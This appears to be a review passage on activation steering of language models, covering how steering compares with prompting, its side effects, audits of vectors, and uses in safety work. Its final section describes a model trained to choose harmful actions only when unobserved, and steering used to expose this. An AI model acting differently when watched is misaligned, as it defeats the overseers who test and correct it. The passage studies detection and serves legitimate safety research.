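Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about changes of wording. The study tested 12 tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight wordings, from "The opposite of X is" to "antonym(X) =". When Nadaf took a vector from one wording and applied it to another, accuracy fell by an average of only 2 to 6 percentage points on tasks where steering worked at all.

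Nadaf calls these vectors function vectors, which is confusing because the method is much closer to contrastive activation addition than to that of Todd and colleagues, who sum attention-head outputs. Nadaf recorded the residual stream at the last token for 15 prompts with five worked examples and for the same 15 without examples, then subtracted one average from the other.

This difference may explain some of the disagreement with Opiełka and colleagues, but there is a simpler reason. Nadaf's eight wordings are all English prompts that call for a short open answer, whereas a switch to French or to multiple choice is a much bigger change. Nadaf also found that similarity between two vectors said almost nothing about whether one would work on the other's wording, once the task was known. Vectors at right angles can therefore have much the same effect, as they did for Braun and colleagues.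 (Agreement among the contrast pairs that make up one vector is a separate matter, and there the similarity was informative.)

The wording used to create a vector still mattered. In the base Llama model, the accuracy of antonym vectors ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the wording, with each vector tested on the wording it came from. A user can easily make a bad vector, although a good one works well on other wordings too.

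Before running the experiments, Nadaf predicted each task's steered accuracy from its type, expecting steering to work fairly well for word-level knowledge and fail for operations on letters. Six of the 12 predictions were far too low. Nadaf expected at most 5% accuracy for putting a word in capitals, but the average was 47%. The model's accuracy with no examples and no steering did predict success. Across tasks, it correlated with steered accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model.

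Accuracy with five examples seems to predict steered accuracy even better than zero-shot accuracy does. When the task was to name the category a word belongs to, steering reached 8.5% accuracy in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma. Five-example accuracy was close to this, at 9% and 92%, while zero-shot accuracy was 4% and 21%. Calculated from Nadaf's figures, the correlation between five-example and steered accuracy is about 0.92 in base Llama and 0.94 in base Mistral, compared with 0.87 in both for zero-shot accuracy. This makes sense because the vectors came from prompts with five examples, and a vector can't capture the task if those examples don't get the model to do it.

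Nadaf's one task about tone was to reverse the sentiment of a short text. Steered accuracy was between 4.5% and 19.8%, but the models scored only 0% to 5% with five worked examples. Models of this size can usually do this task, so the scoring probably missed many good answers. The low steered scores are therefore very weak evidence for or against steering, even though they appear to match the 2024 finding that such vectors fail on sentiment.

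### Predicting success from the first few words

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested broad instructions on a much larger scale, with 150 target concepts, 50 prompts and 1.4 million steered responses from three small models. One kind of vector they used was a difference of averages, and the other came from a classifier trained to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. A language model judged whether each response showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently.

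Only 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. This seems to be an average over all the steering strengths tested, including many that were bound to be too weak or too strong, so it understates what a well-chosen strength can do. As strength rose, success increased and then fell as the text broke down. The useful range was wide for some concepts and very narrow for others, but it varied less between prompts.

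Surface features, such as using emojis or writing in capitals, were the hardest to steer. Steering succeeded 7% to 15% of the time for these features, compared with 13% to 27% for personas, topics and overall style. This agrees loosely with the 2024 result that in-context vectors are better at tone than at exact operations. Nadaf did succeed with capitals, but turning one word into capitals is a much smaller task than writing a whole response that way.

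Fan and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a few early tokens whether a steering attempt would be too weak, successful or too strong. It compares the model's activations on the same text with and without steering. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored around 0.7 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the three outcomes. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of the attempts that were too strong, but often misclassified successful ones as too weak.

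The most useful clues were how closely the steered activations, and the change that steering had caused in them, lined up with the vector's direction. The size of the change mattered less. That fits Braun's finding that behaviors that are hard to steer differ from easy ones in how consistent their directions are, not their lengths. When the program chose up to 20 strengths to try for each prompt, it found a successful one about 98% as often as a full search did, while the models generated about 11% as much text. But it can evaluate a vector only after the model has started writing with it, so it is more useful for tuning steering than for explaining why a vector works or fails.

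### What is left of the 2024 explanation

Precise tasks do tend to rely on a few attention heads. Opiełka and colleagues also found that most heads have no measurable effect on the answer and a few have a large one. But a perfectly precise task can still need many heads, so precision can't be the whole reason function vectors work. The idea that broad behaviors lack a small set of heads that carries them has had little further testing since Brumley and colleagues' paper. Later tests of true function vectors all used tasks with short, definite answers, and none tried detoxification or rewriting reviews.

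Brumley and colleagues' explanation of in-context vectors has held up less well. They doubted that a single direction could contain the mechanism for a precise task. Nadaf's vectors are single directions, yet with them Gemma named capitals with 93% accuracy in the base model and 98% in the instruction-tuned one. A vector doesn't need to contain the mechanism if it only triggers an ability the model already has, as earlier work by Todd and colleagues had suggested. The 2024 in-context vectors may have done worse because Brumley and colleagues built them by contrasting right answers with random words, or because they applied them at every layer, while Nadaf used only one.

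The evidence is mixed on whether steering fails because of the task or the model. Tan and colleagues found the same behaviors hard to steer in two quite different models, which suggests the task is the cause. But Da Silva and colleagues found almost no consistency between models, and Nadaf found one task that was nearly impossible to steer in Llama and easy in Gemma. Steering may work differently on questions about a chatbot's opinions than on puzzles about single words, so both sets of findings could be right. Settling this would take one experiment with both kinds of vector and both kinds of task in many models, scored against what each model can do with good examples in its prompt.

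## Whether steering is dependable enough for safety uses

In November 2024, the month of the comparison, three of Brumley's co-authors and three other researchers published a wider critique of steering, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). It concluded that steering needed much more research before it could be a reliable tool. Tests have improved a great deal since then, and they mostly show that an ordinary prompt does the same job with less damage. Steering looks more promising during training and in safety testing, though the evidence for these uses is limited.

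### The 2024 critique

Some of the critique repeated earlier findings, such as that some vectors push a model the wrong way on many inputs. Braun and colleagues added that steering usually reduces a model's general ability. In one study they cited, steering sometimes worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation used for the model's main training would have.

They also thought that published results flattered the method. Researchers often used multiple-choice questions, and they tested each new method on their own data, where it did well. A month earlier, Itamar Pres and colleagues had listed four things that evaluations lacked:

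- The model should write its own text instead of choosing between given answers.
- The score should use the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, not just the words it happens to produce.
- Every behavior should go through the same test, so that the scores are comparable.
- The results should include a meaningful baseline.

When Pres and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition this way, it worked less well on a variety of behaviors than earlier papers had reported.

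In a footnote, Braun and colleagues conceded that vectors that work on familiar prompts tend to work on unfamiliar ones too. A developer could therefore check a vector in a few contexts with little effort, and steering might suit some specific uses. This argument is reasonable for a narrow, well-defined behavior but weaker for rare failures, which a few test prompts are unlikely to reveal.

### Steering against prompting

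In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, the first large test to compare steering methods on the same tasks. They took 500 concepts per task, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from lists of features in Google's Gemma 2 models that an automated tool had labeled. Each method could learn a concept from 144 example responses, half of which expressed it. The researchers then steered Gemma's replies to ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five to score the method.

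A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method can't score well by making the model write only about bridges.

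Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.89 over four combinations of model and layer. A language model wrote one prompt for each concept. Three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. The best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.54, and the plain difference of averages, which is close to contrastive activation addition, averaged 0.24.

Two methods from May 2026 did better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, first examined what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token equally. They therefore trained a gate that sets the strength separately for each token:

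new activation = old activation + strength × gate(old activation) × vector

The gate multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. The best version has a vector and a gate for every layer, trained to reproduce the prompt's effect.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes a description of the concept as input and changes the activations in three small steps. The scores below are for the concepts from layer 20 of each model.

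| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | Wu and colleagues |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.722 | 0.777 | Wu and colleagues |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | Wu and colleagues |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 | Wu and colleagues |
| Gated vectors, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Trained network | 1.025 | 1.185 | Jin and colleagues |

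On concepts missing from its training data, the network scored 1.015 on the small model, against 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model it scored 1.113 against 1.091, a difference that could easily be noise. The network and the gated vectors also give up much of the simplicity that made steering attractive in 2023. The network has 98 million trained parameters even for the small model, and the gated vectors learn from a prompt that already works.

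The low scores in the table may still overstate the effect of steering. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), three models scored about 0.16 on a set of 50 concepts without steering. If Wu and colleagues' models started from a similar level, 0.178 is hardly an improvement. The same paper reports a test that counted only replies above a minimum standard of fluency and relevance. As the standard rose, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

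The choice of concepts also matters, because a safety team would care more about a broad concept like honesty than a specific one like bridges. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes the AxBench concepts for often being very fine-grained, and Wu and colleagues admitted that the automatic labels tended to miss high-level abstractions.

### Damage to other abilities and behaviors

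The broadest test so far is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), which compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. It measured how strongly the models expressed the target concept, as well as their fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Any steering method that produced stronger expression of the concept than prompting also did more damage overall.

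Yang and colleagues' results for English instructions on the small model show that a method can beat prompting on AxBench and still be worse to use. The prompt raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while Heyman and Vandeputte's gated vectors raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. When Yang and colleagues switched to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods expressed the concept about as well as before, but 11 of 13 lowered relevance more than they had in English. The 2024 concession was therefore about half right, since the intended effect carries over but the side effects often get worse.

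The overall damage score weights eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently. The test may also have understated how well Jin and colleagues' network can perform, because Yang and colleagues trained it on only 500 concepts. Jin and colleagues had trained it on 16,000, and when trained on 1,900 it still did worse than prompting on new concepts.

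Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked specifically at what happens to other safety-related behaviors. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with targets that included reducing social bias and reducing made-up claims. For each test of the target behavior, they measured

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

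so that raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, half of the possible improvement. For everything else they measured "entanglement", which is the square root of the average squared change. If three other scores change by +0.03, −0.04 and 0, the entanglement is about 0.03. Squaring removes the signs, so an unplanned improvement counts as much as a loss.

The results depended on the combination of method, model and target. Contrastive activation addition reduced bias fairly well in Llama, where its effectiveness was 4.3 times its entanglement, but its effectiveness was below zero in Gemma and Qwen. No method reduced bias by more than a fifth of the possible amount. Reasoning scores barely moved, but social behaviors such as sycophancy changed much more, and in the worst case performance on them fell by 76%. Steering models away from made-up claims shifted their political opinions to the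 left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when it targets something else.

Siu and colleagues reduced these side effects by applying the vector only to prompts that resembled those it was meant for. This worked well for most targets but not for bias, because ordinary prompts were similar enough to the bias prompts to trigger the steering.

### Whether a vector does what its label says

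A vector labeled "less sycophantic" might work by making the model disagree with everybody. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) checks for this kind of mistake by comparing a vector with several kinds of random direction. It adjusts the strengths so that every direction disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

Luo and colleagues' main case was an anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B, made by contrastive activation addition. Its average effect was larger than that of any of 320 random directions. In a harder comparison, they kept the original contrast pairs but chose at random which text in each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 vectors made this way beat the real one, so it failed the strict threshold they had set in advance.

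But scrambling had not removed the concept. A quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four winners were all above 0.8. They probably won because they were nearly identical to the real vector, so this failure is weak evidence against steering.

The other results are more worrying for safety. On about one question in twenty, the anti-sycophancy vector moved the score in the wrong direction by at least 1.5, compared with an average gain of 4.2. Luo and colleagues could not show that the vector did better than random directions on these worst cases, but they had not established how sensitive that check was. On a separate set of questions, the shift in scores carried over only in Qwen, and no gain in accuracy carried over in any model they had selected.

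Vectors for switching from English to French passed the audit in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, small departures from the statistical assumptions could overturn these passes. Luo and colleagues also had three people rate free-form answers, and found that their automatic judge agreed with the human raters too poorly to be trusted. AxBench and Yang and colleagues' suite both rely on automatic judges, though for different ratings.

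No benchmark yet quite matches the one Brumley and colleagues asked for, which would cover precise tasks, broad behaviors and side effects together. AxBench and the suite by Yang and colleagues test steering toward concepts, and the suite's 23 methods include neither function vectors nor in-context vectors. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) covers eight behaviors, such as power-seeking, but only with multiple-choice questions, the format that Pres and colleagues had criticized.

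Heyman and Vandeputte's own experiments come closer, because they tested both personality traits and exact formatting instructions, and checked coherence. Their best method beat prompting on the traits but not consistently on formatting. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of formatting instructions with this method and 85.7% with a prompt. Combining the prompt with gated vectors at a single layer raised the rate to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, so steering may be more useful as an addition to prompts than as a replacement.

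### Correcting a deployed model

Google DeepMind trained steering vectors to make a commercial model, Gemini 1.5, more truthful. Alexander Turner, first author on the activation addition paper, and Mark Kurzeja reported the results in 2025. On an early version of the model, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and beat worked examples in the prompt. After Google updated the model, prompting improved so much that this advantage disappeared. Steering reached 92.6%, while a prompt with 256 worked examples reached 95%. The team ended the project and called the result largely negative.

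Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to make vectors for character traits. A developer describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and the system writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two sets of responses. The researchers used these vectors to monitor two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The further the activations were along the vector's direction before a reply, the more likely the reply was to show the trait. This monitoring only reads the activations, so it can't make the answers worse.

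Steering can make a model less capable or less coherent. When Anthropic's researchers trained models on data that gave them bad traits and then subtracted the vectors for those traits during use, the traits receded but the models lost general ability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested steering with features from sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting activations into many separate features. Llama 8B scored about 4.6 out of 5 for coherence with a simple prompt, but its median score under automatic feature steering was around 2.

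Heyman and Vandeputte also used the original code to compare persona vectors with prompts for making models evil, sycophantic or prone to making up facts. At the same level of coherence as prompting, the vectors scored 30 out of 100 for producing these traits in Llama and 35 in Qwen, while prompting scored 96 and 72. Their gated vectors did better than prompting in both models. However, the test measured how well each method induced the traits, and a safety team would want to suppress them.

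The best argument for steering a deployed model is that users can get a model to ignore its instructions. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that their trained vectors resisted jailbreak prompts that defeated prompt-based control. That resistance could justify some loss of quality in a model that faces hostile users, though it matters much less for an ordinary change of tone.

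### Shaping training

Anthropic's researchers had more success when they used persona vectors during training. They added the vector for a bad trait while the model was learning from bad data. Suppose that training on wrong answers to math problems tends to make a model sycophantic. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy, training shifts the weights less toward it. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the model is less sycophantic than it otherwise would have been.

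This limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. It also avoids the main problem with steering a deployed model, since nothing changes the activations after training. The developer can therefore test the finished model in the usual ways. However, the developer has to know which trait to guard against. The experiments also used data chosen to produce bad traits in small models, so it isn't clear how much the method would help in a large company's ordinary training.

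The vectors can also screen data before training. Anthropic's researchers used them to score samples from a large collection of real conversations, and models trained on the samples that scored highest for sycophancy became more sycophantic. A language model checking for the trait had not flagged some of these samples. Requests for romantic roleplay, for example, scored high on sycophancy. Screening may be the most practical use of the vectors, and it doesn't require steering the finished model.

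### Testing a model before release

In reply to the Gemini report, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects supervision, and that telling it to be honest might not help. If prompts can't be trusted to reveal or change what a model would do, their advantage over steering on TruthfulQA matters less.

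Contrast pairs are a problem here because the tester may have no examples of the bad behavior. The researchers therefore made each vector from a single prompt, adjusting the vector's numbers until adding it maximized the probability of a chosen answer or minimized that of an unwanted one.

They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implied that nobody was watching. The vectors came from prompts on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched the model to the harmful action in 93.4% of the cases where it had behaved well. Subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action in 83.4% of the cases where it had behaved badly. Contrastive activation addition had failed here in an earlier study, where both adding and subtracting the vector led to harmful choices.

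These are impressive figures for one training example, but they come from the best of several vectors, and the results varied considerably with the prompt. The model also had to choose between only two actions. More importantly, the experiment used a single deceptive model and no honest one for comparison. A strong enough vector might make an honest model choose harmful actions too, and then a developer could not use the test to distinguish the two. The researchers did show that the vector could control the behavior, which is useful but far from enough for a working lie detector.

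Larger models may be harder to test this way. In a small experiment described in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a vector meant to make models call a caracara an owl worked on smaller models, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The experiment used only one question, so it is weak evidence. But most of the experiments above used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and developers would most want to test their largest models.
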